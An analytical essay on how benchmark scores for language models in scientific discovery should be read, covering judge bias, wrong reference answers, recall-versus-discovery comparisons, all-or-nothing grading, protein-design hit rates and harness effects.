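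*RealMath-Eval* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt DeepSeek-V3.2's grading. It compared four judges on 224 mathematical solutions written by language models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a mean squared error of 7.12, compared with 1.24 to 2.55 for the other three. Grading a mathematical argument is harder than matching an answer to a reference, and the expert check on DBench-Bio is more direct evidence. But regrading a sample with another judge would take little effort.

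A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because the related model's answers may be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using conditions that a program could check. When an answer failed a condition, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the condition as met if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

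DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore have scored its own answers too highly on DBench-Bio. That bias can't explain why the GPT-5 models came first, but it may have made their lead look smaller.

Studies disagree on whether language-model judges favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama judges preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used one method on general conversations and measured a negligible length bias in all 21 judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) detected a length bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, although their bias towards answers in a particular position had almost disappeared. The result seems to depend on the judge and the method, so benchmark designers need to test their own judge on the kind of answers it will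 grade.

Longer answers may score higher on DBench-Bio even with an unbiased judge. An answer that lists five possible mechanisms is more likely to include the right one than an answer that gives only one, and the grading instructions don't specify how to treat the extra guesses.

The usual remedy for these biases is to use several judges. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific documents, five models from different developers vote on each answer. Pombal and colleagues found that combining judges reduced favouritism but didn't eliminate it. Voting can't correct an error that most of the judges make, and in *CulturalRiddles* the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

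### When the reference answer is wrong

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Another question, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. A model that assumed 1 million would be marked wrong even if the grader allowed a 10% error.

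*HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the same benchmark, includes an example about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, because acceptance depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which are identical in this case.

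Yeadon and colleagues also tested how wrong references affect a judge. They asked seven models to look for errors in solutions with wrong final answers, and gave them either the true answer or the solution's own wrong answer labelled as correct. The share of solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower with the wrong answer than with the true one, and 39 points lower than with no reference answer.

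The opposite error was nearly as damaging. The models flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when those solutions conflicted with a false reference. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a specific reasoning step instead of only reporting that the final answers differed.

A judge's instructions can make the effect of a wrong reference answer worse. The judge in *SCI-Verifier* is told to always treat the reference as correct. *FindLink* (2026), a benchmark on connections between scientific findings, gives its judge separate evidence and instructs it to use the reference only to see what an answer should cover. Someone has to collect that evidence, but the judge can use it to notice when the reference is wrong.

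### Right conclusions from bad reasoning

One of the physics questions asked what happens to a violin when a player fits a mute, including whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. A model answered "down", but its explanation was that the amplitude of the vibration would decrease, which is a different quantity. The answer was still correct, because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency.

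Yeadon and colleagues found reasoning errors in 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them, including the violin solution. In the others, the model corrected the mistake or the mistake didn't affect the conclusion.

A model is more likely to get the right answer by luck when there are few to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning in mathematics, but often chose the better of two responses for poor reasons. A bare "yes" to DBench-Bio's question about whether two kinds of autophagy differ is therefore weak evidence of understanding, while the right enzyme is much harder to name by luck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring would reward a correct conclusion from flawed reasoning, and recommend that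 future tests also grade the reasoning process.

To grade the process, testers must have the model write out its steps, and they must agree on what counts as an error. Even experts find this difficult. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a separate debate between two language models. The labels matched on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both sets of labels included a first error, it was at the same step only 51% of the time.

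Giving models the correct final answer raised the share of errors they detected by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but didn't clearly help them find errors in the argument when the answer was right. Specialised checkers also miss flawed reasoning behind correct answers. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), four models built for judging gave the right verdict on only 42% to 68% of solutions that reached a valid answer through invalid reasoning. In *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, two automatic checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers.

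Stronger general models are better at detecting flawed solutions. Without seeing the reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed physics solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. It could help experts decide which solutions to read first, though it would miss about a quarter of the flawed ones.

In biology, a process grader would also need the earlier literature. For the brusatol question, it would check that published studies supported each step in the model's reasoning and that the model had presented its conclusion as a hypothesis. An answer could then earn credit for its reasoning without naming the enzyme P4HA2.

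## How scores on discovery tests relate to scores on recall tests

Developers often announce a new model with its GPQA score. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high score is a sign that a model can do research. It used a benchmark called the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), which has 1,125 questions based on common research tasks, and eight projects in which a model proposes hypotheses, receives results and revises its ideas.

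### Questions from 43 research scenarios

Panels of specialists listed tasks in their own work that a model could plausibly help with, such as choosing the gene most likely to cause an inherited trait. They settled on 43 of these tasks and collected at least five questions for each.

| Field | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
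| Materials science | 486 | 0.75 | GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 particularly difficult GPQA questions. Song and colleagues conclude that even perfect mastery of isolated science questions would not make a model ready for discovery.

Scores varied much more between scenarios than between fields. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, planning how to make a molecule by working backwards to simpler ingredients. It scored only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which reflect the surroundings of each hydrogen and carbon atom.

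Part of this difference may come from the format. The retrosynthesis questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. The NMR questions are open-ended. For example, one gives the formula C₁₃H₁₂OSe and a list of peaks, and the model has to write out the complete structure. Nearly correct structures earn partial credit, so GPT-5 got at most 23% of the NMR questions exactly right.

### Comparing 0.86 with 0.60

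Format also complicates the comparison with GPQA. A common correction for guessing is:

adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-5's GPQA score from 0.86 to 0.81, because each question has four options. The same correction would lower a score of 0.75 to 0.67 on four-option questions and to 0.50 on true-or-false questions, but would leave it unchanged on questions where the model writes its own answer. SDE's average score on materials questions combines all three formats.

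Giving a model answer options can change its score by as much as some of the gaps between SDE and GPQA scores. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69% on multiple-choice questions and 57% on open-ended ones, a difference of 12 points. By comparison, GPT-5's materials score on SDE was 11 points below its GPQA-Diamond score.

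SDE's questions may also be harder. Song and colleagues deliberately included some tasks that human experts would find very hard without tools, such as inferring the oxidation and spin states of a metal complex from its structure alone. OpenAI gives an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA, but SDE has no human baseline, so a score of 0.60 on SDE could be better or worse than a specialist's.

Memorisation is a weak explanation for the gap, because the answers to many SDE questions were public too. Some of the chemistry questions come from GPQA itself and others from a database of patented reactions, while most of the biology questions come from established databases. Two hundred of the materials questions are about whether a compound is flammable, toxic to inhale or corrosive to metals, and the correct labels come from existing records. By the definitions used here, much of SDE therefore tests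 recall, although its questions are about research topics.

If models score lower on SDE than on GPQA even though many SDE answers were public, the gap can't show that their GPQA scores come from memory. A published answer may still be hard to recall, though, especially if it appears once in a large table.

### Mistakes the models share

Song and colleagues compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.8. This would happen even if the models had little else in common, because all of them should score higher on a four-option question than on writing out a molecular structure.

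Results on individual questions are more informative. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* gives the breakdown for two scenarios:

| | Making porous crystals | Properties of metal complexes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 22 | 10 |
| Correct answers, all four models together | 78% | 25% |
| Questions that all four models failed | 4 | 4 |
| Expected number if errors were independent | less than 0.1 | about 3 |

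The last row follows from the others. If four models each fail 22% of questions independently, all four will fail the same question only 0.2% of the time. The models' errors on porous crystals clearly overlap. On metal complexes, four shared failures are close to what weak models would produce by making unrelated mistakes.

Song and colleagues suggest that shared errors come from similar training data. Some questions may also be hard for all models, and a wrong reference answer would make four good models fail together. In any of these cases, a majority vote among models would not help much on those questions.

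*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of GPQA questions. Two models with the same score can therefore be useful for different things.

Song and colleagues also collected the two questions in each scenario on which the leading models made the most mistakes. On these 86 questions, GPT-5-pro, which cost about 12 times as much as GPT-5, scored 0.224, while every other model scored below 0.12. Its lead is probably exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have chosen questions that the four models above got wrong, without considering GPT-5-pro's answers.

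### From questions to projects

In the projects, the model repeatedly proposes candidates, such as molecules or formulas. A program scores them by simulation or from existing data, and the scores go into the model's next prompt. Because of the cost, Song and colleagues ran the full set of projects with only four models (GPT-5, its non-reasoning version GPT-5-chat, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and none of them was best at everything.

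Question scores sometimes predicted performance on discovery projects. Leading models did well on questions about algebra and were also good at finding formulas for simulated physical systems. GPT-5 met the accuracy standard on 55% of these problems, compared with 14% for PySR, a conventional formula-finding program. The models were weaker on questions about quantum information and condensed matter. In a related project, they had to find the lowest-energy arrangement of 12 magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, from only 4,096 possibilities. GPT-5 reached an energy of −13.16, while DeepSeek-R1 and a standard optimisation method both found the true minimum of −19.98.

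The models' results on the metal-complex project were very different from their results on the questions. A metal complex is a metal atom with other molecules, called ligands, attached to it. The models had to find the palladium complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts its electrons. A pool of 50 ligands allowed 1.37 million possible complexes. Each run began with 20 random complexes whose properties were known, and the model proposed ten more per round. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best complex, typically after fewer than 100 proposals.

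Luck is a poor explanation for the models' success, although Song and colleagues partly credit serendipity. When they repeated the search from five different sets of starting complexes, all three models succeeded every time. The task wasn't trivial either, since GPT-5-chat failed every time.

The result is less surprising given that the questions were about oxidation states, spin states and redox potentials, and the model had to answer them without running a calculation. In the project, it received the calculated polarisability of every valid complex it proposed. It could compare complexes, identify which ligands raised the value and combine them without understanding the underlying chemistry. The low question scores are also based on only ten questions about complexes and eight about redox potentials.

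In retrosynthesis, by contrast, the language models could plan some routes, but they did much worse on the project than a score of 0.85 on the questions might suggest. The project required them to plan a complete route from a target molecule back to ingredients that a laboratory can buy. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 53 of the 100 targets, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 42. Six conventional planning systems solved between 26 and 83, and GPT-5 beat two of them.

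A typical question offers four possible steps and asks which is the poor choice. The project requires the model to propose the steps itself, and one bad step can ruin a route. A model that got each step right 85% of the time would complete a four-step route on the first try only about half the time (0.85⁴ = 0.52). Only 29% of the steps GPT-5 proposed were valid, although it could make many attempts at each target.

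Some of these failures had little to do with chemistry. GPT-5 often wrote molecules in invalid notation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often lost track of which molecules it still had to make. In 59% of GPT-5's steps, the reaction was missing from the project's database. Most of those reactions may well be wrong, but this check would also reject a valid reaction that nobody had recorded, so the test could count a real discovery as a failure.

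GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, solved 60 targets, the most of any language model. Song and colleagues ran each model only once, and a difference of seven targets out of 100 could easily be due to chance.

Eight projects and four models give too few results to measure how well question scores predict project scores. The questions are also only loosely matched to the projects. Song and colleagues paired the project on improving proteins with questions about where proteins sit in a cell, how to deliver gene-editing tools and which drug-like molecules have similar properties. None of these questions tests whether a model knows how a mutation affects a protein, so even a perfect score might be weak evidence of how well a model would do on the project.

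### MMLU-Pro beside DBench-Bio

Yang and colleagues tested the same models on DBench-Bio, their set of questions from new biology papers, and on the biology section of MMLU-Pro. In thinking mode, the models scored consistently above 90% on MMLU-Pro but low on DBench-Bio. Yang and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the MMLU-Pro scores, and that models are poor at combining what they know.

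Both claims may be true, but comparing MMLU-Pro and DBench-Bio scores can't establish either. MMLU-Pro uses multiple-choice questions, while DBench-Bio rates free-form answers against one paper's finding. A model could therefore understand biology equally well in both tests and still score much lower on DBench-Bio.

Comparing rankings avoids the problem of different scales. Gemini-3-Flash led on MMLU-Pro but did relatively poorly on DBench-Bio. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that retaining knowledge and discovering it are different abilities. However, they also describe the differences between thinking models on MMLU-Pro as negligible. Coming first therefore means little, and the change in order isn't surprising.

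*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on which models propose hypotheses, offers some support for their view. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 13th and Gemini 3 Flash 15th, far behind Claude and GPT models. But a language model judges the hypotheses there too, and it may give Gemini models lower scores because of their writing style. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest score on SciPredict, so Gemini models aren't generally bad at questions about unseen findings.

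Baichuan-M2 scored lowest on both the discovery test and the recall test. Yang and colleagues conclude that basic knowledge is a prerequisite for discovery. That is plausible, since a model can't combine facts it doesn't have, but one model's low scores are weak evidence. Baichuan-M2 is also much smaller than the leading models, and small models tend to do worse on almost everything.

FrontierScience allows a similar comparison within one benchmark. The scores in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* show a large gap between the olympiad-style questions and the research tasks, but much the same ranking:

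| Model | Olympiad questions | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |

There were exceptions. GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the research tasks, while GPT-5.1, released between them, scored only about 19%. Recall scores can therefore predict fairly well which models will do better on research tasks, even when the average score on those tasks is low.

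### Newer models

GPQA has become much less useful for telling the best models apart. When it appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to OpenAI. The announcement of a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has scores for six models from 2026 on GPQA-Diamond and on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
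|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.5% | 36.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% |

The GPQA scores differ by at most 3.4 points, or about seven questions, while the FrontierMath scores differ by 61 points. Someone choosing a model for mathematical research by its GPQA score might pick Gemini 3.7 Flash over Claude Fable 5.1. However, GPQA doesn't cover mathematics, so comparing these scores doesn't isolate the difference between recall and discovery.

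*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides a comparison closer to scientific research. Agents buy experiments on simulated systems and have to work out what each system contains, including parts they can't measure. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models solved between 17 and 24. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is 12.5 percentage points on this test, compared with 2.3 on GPQA-Diamond.

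In more than half of the failed investigations (268 of 490), the agent had collected enough data but hadn't found equations with the right structure. Ji and colleagues showed this by fitting the true equations to the data from the agent's own experiments, which was enough to pass the hidden tests. Multiple-choice questions seldom test the ability to find the right structure, because the question writer has already chosen the possible explanations.

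Low scores don't guarantee that a test separates models well. OpenAI also reports results from three tests in biology and medicinal chemistry. GPT-6 Astra scored between 37% and 61% on these tests, but it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by less than five points on each, and by less than one point on LifeSciBench.

The pass mark also affects how large the difference between models looks. In the simulated worlds of Wiemann and colleagues' DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5's explanations scored 0.59 on average and GPT-5.4's scored 0.29, about a twofold difference. But with the pass mark for explanations at 0.9, GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% of worlds at the first attempt and GPT-5.4 passed 0.9%, about a 24-fold difference.

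### Construct validity

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. SDE is named for scientific discovery, but one of its sample questions, about which of four inequalities in probability theory rely on a particular function, can be answered from any good textbook.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) concludes that the total score on MMLU, a recall test and the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, also mixes separate abilities and mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. Paquin and Jain analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU's 14,042 questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right, then checked how far the complexity of the question's text explained that difficulty. The relationship differed between science and technology subjects and the rest. Scores on MMLU-Pro,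 whose designers tried to include more reasoning, may depend less on retrieving facts.

A single score can also hide differences within research ability. *DISCERN* (2026), which profiles how models work as scientists, gives GPT-6 Astra 91 out of 100 for handling challenges to its evidence and Claude Opus 5 84. For judging clean data, GPT-6 Astra gets 42 and Claude Opus 5 gets 71, so which model is the better scientist depends on how one weights these skills.

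In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of 0.87 across 41 open-weight models. This might mean that both tests measure scientific knowledge, but tests of unrelated abilities could also correlate strongly if both abilities improve with model size. The 41 models differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to do better on both tests. For example, the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) scored 14.7% on MMLU-Pro, and the version with 4 billion scored 43.6%.

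Kearns developed a statistical method to deal with this, called the structured capabilities model. Social scientists usually look for a few hidden abilities that explain many test scores. When researchers did this with language models, the main "ability" they found was largely a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have a different approach, based on the regular improvement of models as they grow, but it ignores errors in the benchmark scores. Kearns combined the two:

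model size → capabilities → benchmark scores (with measurement error)

A language model's size can influence each capability, but models of the same size can still differ. Benchmark scores depend on these capabilities and on errors such as badly written questions. Kearns fitted this statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. It described the data better than the social scientists' approach after adjusting for complexity, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the computer scientists' approach.

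The method could help settle whether discovery tests measure something that recall tests don't. If some models did better than others of their size on the discovery tests DBench-Bio, SciPredict and Unsatz, but not on the recall tests GPQA or MMLU-Pro, that would suggest a separate ability. If all five scores rose and fell together, discovery tests might only be harder versions of recall tests.

Analyzing how discovery scores relate to recall scores requires many models that have all taken the same tests. SDE and DBench-Bio each have scores for 11 models and Unsatz has nine, but the lists overlap little. Developers also rarely publish the size of their strongest models. Open-weight models have known sizes, but many score zero on the hardest discovery tests. In DiscoverPhysics, for example, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B passed no worlds, even with five attempts. Their average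 explanation scores were 0.22, 0.14 and 0.10, so partial credit would show differences between them that the pass rate does not.

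## What a low overall score shows

A model that scores 24% on a discovery test may be poor at deriving new answers. But it may also have derived most of the answers that anyone could, on a test where many questions were unanswerable. The score combines several things:

share marked correct = A × D × G + W

- A is the share of questions that someone could answer from the information given.
- D is the share of those answerable questions for which the model derives the answer.
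- G is the share of derived answers that the grader accepts.
- W is everything else the grader accepts, such as lucky guesses and wrong answers that look right, as a share of all questions.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and 40 of them are answerable. The model derives the answers to 28 of these (70%), and the grader accepts 85% of the 28. If the grader accepts nothing else, the score is:

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.24

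The model has derived 70% of what it could have derived, and its score is still only 24%. Other invented cases give the same score for different reasons:

| Main problem | Answerable (A) | Derived if answerable (D) | Accepted if derived (G) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 40% | 70% | 85% | 24% |
| Weak model | 85% | 33% | 85% | 24% |
| Grader rejects good answers | 85% | 70% | 40% | 24% |

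Multiplying the three shares doesn't assume that they are independent, because each is a share of what remains after the one before. W usually makes a smaller difference on a low-scoring test, but not always. If the grader in the first case also accepted 5% of the 72 answers that the model hadn't derived, the score would rise to 27%.

Testers can estimate G and W by having experts regrade a sample of the answers. A is harder to estimate. It is 100% on First Proof, because every problem has a human proof. On SciPredict, experts rated the feasibility of only 156 of the 405 tasks at 4 or 5, which suggests that A is around 40%, but these ratings are opinions. If a tester knows only that between 30% and 60% of the questions are answerable, a score of 24% from the same grader could mean that the model derived anywhere from 47% to 93% of the derivable answers.

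Refusals can also lower a score. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models on biology, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. On the questions they answered, they outscored a pre-release model that had beaten all the others. Those questions may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that the two models knew more biology. A model that refuses 60% of a test's questions and gets 70% of the rest right will score 28%, and that score alone doesn't show that it refused any.

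### Forty conditions and fifty attempts

Some tests count an answer as correct only if it meets every condition in a rubric. If there are 40 conditions and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

The average answer meets 38 of the 40 conditions, but 87% of answers fail because an answer must meet all 40 to pass. This is one reason none of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* passed, although GPT-6 Astra met nearly 98% of the integrity conditions.

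The 13% depends on the conditions being independent, so that missing one doesn't make the model more likely to miss another. In practice, failures often cluster. For example, an agent that loses its experiment logs will fail every condition about logs. At the extremes, a model that meets 95% of the conditions overall could fail every condition in 5% of its answers and pass the other 95% completely, or it could miss exactly two conditions in every answer and pass none.

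Small improvements can also look sudden under this kind of grading. With 40 independent conditions, a model that improves from 95% to 99% on each goes from passing all of them 13% of the time to 67%. Kearns notes that the choice of metric has led researchers to conflicting conclusions about whether models' abilities emerge suddenly.

All-or-nothing grading makes sense when one mistake ruins the result, as a false step can in a proof, but it makes less sense for a paper with one missing file that somebody could supply in a few minutes.

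Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

This again assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time. A 5% success rate could also mean that the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the other 19. The model would then still solve only 5% of the problems after fifty attempts at each.

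Even when the attempts are independent, someone has to identify the correct answers. Fifty attempts with a 5% success rate produce, on average, 2.5 correct answers and 47.5 wrong ones. A checker that approves every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones will approve about seven answers, roughly two-thirds of them wrong. If an expert needs a week to check each of those, the model may not have saved any time. If a program such as Lean can check the answers, a 5% success rate is much more useful. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the 4,000 mathematics problems it received, but mathematicians could use those solutions regardless of how many other attempts had failed.

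### Protein designs that mostly fail

Laboratory tests can also identify successes, though more slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment in which GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on another protein. Such attachment is often the first step towards a drug.

*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 proposed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code. A specialised program, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids for each shape, and two other programs filtered the candidates. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

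An 11% success rate is respectable in protein design, though it would be a terrible exam mark. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early campaigns screened between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, and that in a public dataset of more recent designs, 11% bound their targets. The last two rows of the table come from Shanehsazzadeh's experiment at Anthropic, in which Claude models chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design programs and picked 30 designs per target.

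| Campaign | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, five targets | 35 of 322 | 11% |
| Public dataset, 13 targets | 391 of 3,532 | 11% |
| Open competition, one target (RBX1) | 9 of 245 | 4% |
| Claude models, RBX1 | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| Claude models, 15 targets | 354 of 1,320 | 27% |

A laboratory that needs only one binder for further development can tolerate many failed designs. At a hit rate of 11%, a batch of 20 independent designs would include at least one binder about 90% of the time.

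However, the average hides large differences between targets. Of GPT-6.2's 35 binders, 18 were for the protein IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, a batch of 20 would include at least one binder over 99% of the time for IL-17A but only 27% of the time for TrkA. The TrkA figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single success.

The 11% hit rate also reflects the work of the specialised programs, which had already discarded designs that looked unpromising. The rate for everything GPT-6.2 proposed would probably have been lower. A protein that binds may also do nothing useful, and Faisal reports that OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic.

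The table is not a sound basis for ranking the systems. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that GPT-6.2's hit rate was below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The targets, the filters and the definition of binding can all change a hit rate. Claude used specialised programs to generate its shapes, whereas GPT-6.2 generated the shapes itself, so the difference between Claude's 27% and GPT-6.2's 11% doesn't show which language model knows more about proteins.

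### DBench-Bio's conclusions

Yang and colleagues conclude from the low averages on DBench-Bio that current models rely heavily on memorisation and pattern matching. They also conclude that scaling up pre-training data, the text used in the first and longest stage of training, won't be enough to produce models that can discover new knowledge. They think this will require specialised mechanisms.

The models' DBench-Bio scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, so the formula for A, D, G and W doesn't apply directly. But the same problem arises because some reference answers contain details that nobody could have derived. A perfect reasoner might have worked out most of the brusatol mechanism without being able to name P4HA2, the enzyme that the drug binds to. If the best derivable answers would earn 5 on 40% of the questions and 3 on the rest, the highest average anyone could expect would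 be 3.8. Nobody knows the real figure for DBench-Bio, so we can't tell how far below it the models are.

A human baseline would make a low score easier to interpret. The best model in SciPredict scored only 25%, but the experts scored 20%. Yang and colleagues had biologists check the questions and the grading, but didn't have them answer the questions. Testing people on thousands of new questions every month would be impractical, but the researchers could ask specialists to answer a few hundred questions from their own fields, with the same restricted access to PubMed. If the specialists scored much higher than the models, that would be far stronger evidence of a real weakness in the models than the low score alone.

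The main results also come from asking each model for a single answer. A biologist with the same question would read, propose a mechanism, test it and try another. Models that worked in several steps did better on DBench-Bio, even though they could not run experiments. The single-answer scores therefore underestimate what the same models can do with a better set-up.

The textbook answer about melatonin is some evidence of memorisation, but it can also be the most sensible prediction when the question gives no reason to expect a different mechanism. To distinguish the two, one could add a fact that rules out the usual mechanism, such as that the cells in the experiment lack melatonin receptors. A model that reasons from the facts should then stop giving the receptors as the mechanism, while one that recites the textbook would probably still give them.

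The answer about SYB-1, the pipefish protein, is better evidence of a real fault. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that SYB-1 probably works like other fish immune proteins and might attract immune cells. In its final answer, it stated both ideas as facts. It also described the protein acting on haemocytes, which are invertebrate blood cells, although it had correctly identified the pipefish as a bony fish. A careful reasoner could have avoided these mistakes without knowing the new finding, so the predictability ceiling doesn't explain them.

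The answer about brusatol was less overconfident, qualifying all five of its proposed mechanisms with words such as "likely" and "may". Without counts of each type of failure, the examples can't show that generic or overconfident answers explain most of the low scores.

Extra reasoning raised several models' scores, which is some evidence that they weren't only repeating stored answers. It doesn't prove that they were deriving anything, because the extra reasoning may have helped partly by letting them recall more. The results show only that the tested models rarely reproduced the findings of new biology papers and sometimes gave familiar mechanisms instead. How much of this was due to memorisation is unknown.

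The conclusion about pre-training is weaker, because Yang and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pre-training data. Their 11 models also differ in size, design and later training. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5-Mini, and agents built on stronger models did better. These results are compatible with further gains from scale, but they don't show that pre-training caused the higher scores.

To test Yang and colleagues' claim properly, researchers would need to train a series of otherwise identical models on increasing amounts of text and give them all the same new questions. If the scores levelled off well below those of human specialists, that would be good evidence for the claim.

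### Tools, time and money

Many recent tests evaluate a model together with the harness that gives it tools and instructions. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's own coding agent at the maximum reasoning setting. GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, ran in a minimal harness at its default setting. The researchers state that their scores measure these combinations, not the models alone. If Opus 5.5 does better, part of the difference may come from its tools or from the extra reasoning.

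A limit on the number of steps can greatly lower an agent's score. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, the best of three systems succeeded on 19.8% of tasks with a limit of 10 steps, 36.9% with 20 and 42.7% with 30. The weakest rose from 11.5% with 10 steps to 29.1% with 30. These are not scientific tasks, but an agent that has to search, calculate and check its work can also run out of steps. The three systems ranked in the same order at every limit, but the 10-step scores greatly understated what they could do.

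Without a fixed limit on computation, it is harder to tell whether using more of it causes better results. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, using the same model and reasoning setting. One harness required the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. The harnesses that scored higher also cost more to run. The extra computation may have improved the scores, but an agent that reaches more levels of a game also has more to play, which raises the cost. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't settle this.

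Shanehsazzadeh's protein campaigns are a comparison closer to scientific research. Claude Mythos Preview first worked on 14 targets at once, with 48 hours and $50,000 of computing, or about $3,600 per target. It then worked on one target at a time, with 24 hours and $10,000 for each, and its hit rate rose from 26.7% to 35.1%. The extra computing per target is a plausible reason, but working on one target at a time may also have helped, and the two sets of targets differed slightly.

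Changing the harness doesn't always change a model's score. In preliminary experiments for *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose experiments, OpenAI's o1 and o3 each did equally well in two harnesses, one of which had been simplified for older models that couldn't use tools reliably over long tasks. The choice of harness probably matters most when it prevents a model from doing something it needs to do.

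Limits on money, time and model calls vary so much in this field that a score means little unless the reader knows them. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave its agents $10 of model use and 12 hours for each run. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) limited each agent to 20 to 40 model calls per task and didn't let it carry over anything it had learned from earlier tasks. The researchers had checked in pilot runs that this was enough to finish the tasks, but they say their scores reflect what a minimal harness achieves, not what is achievable in general, which is a much narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

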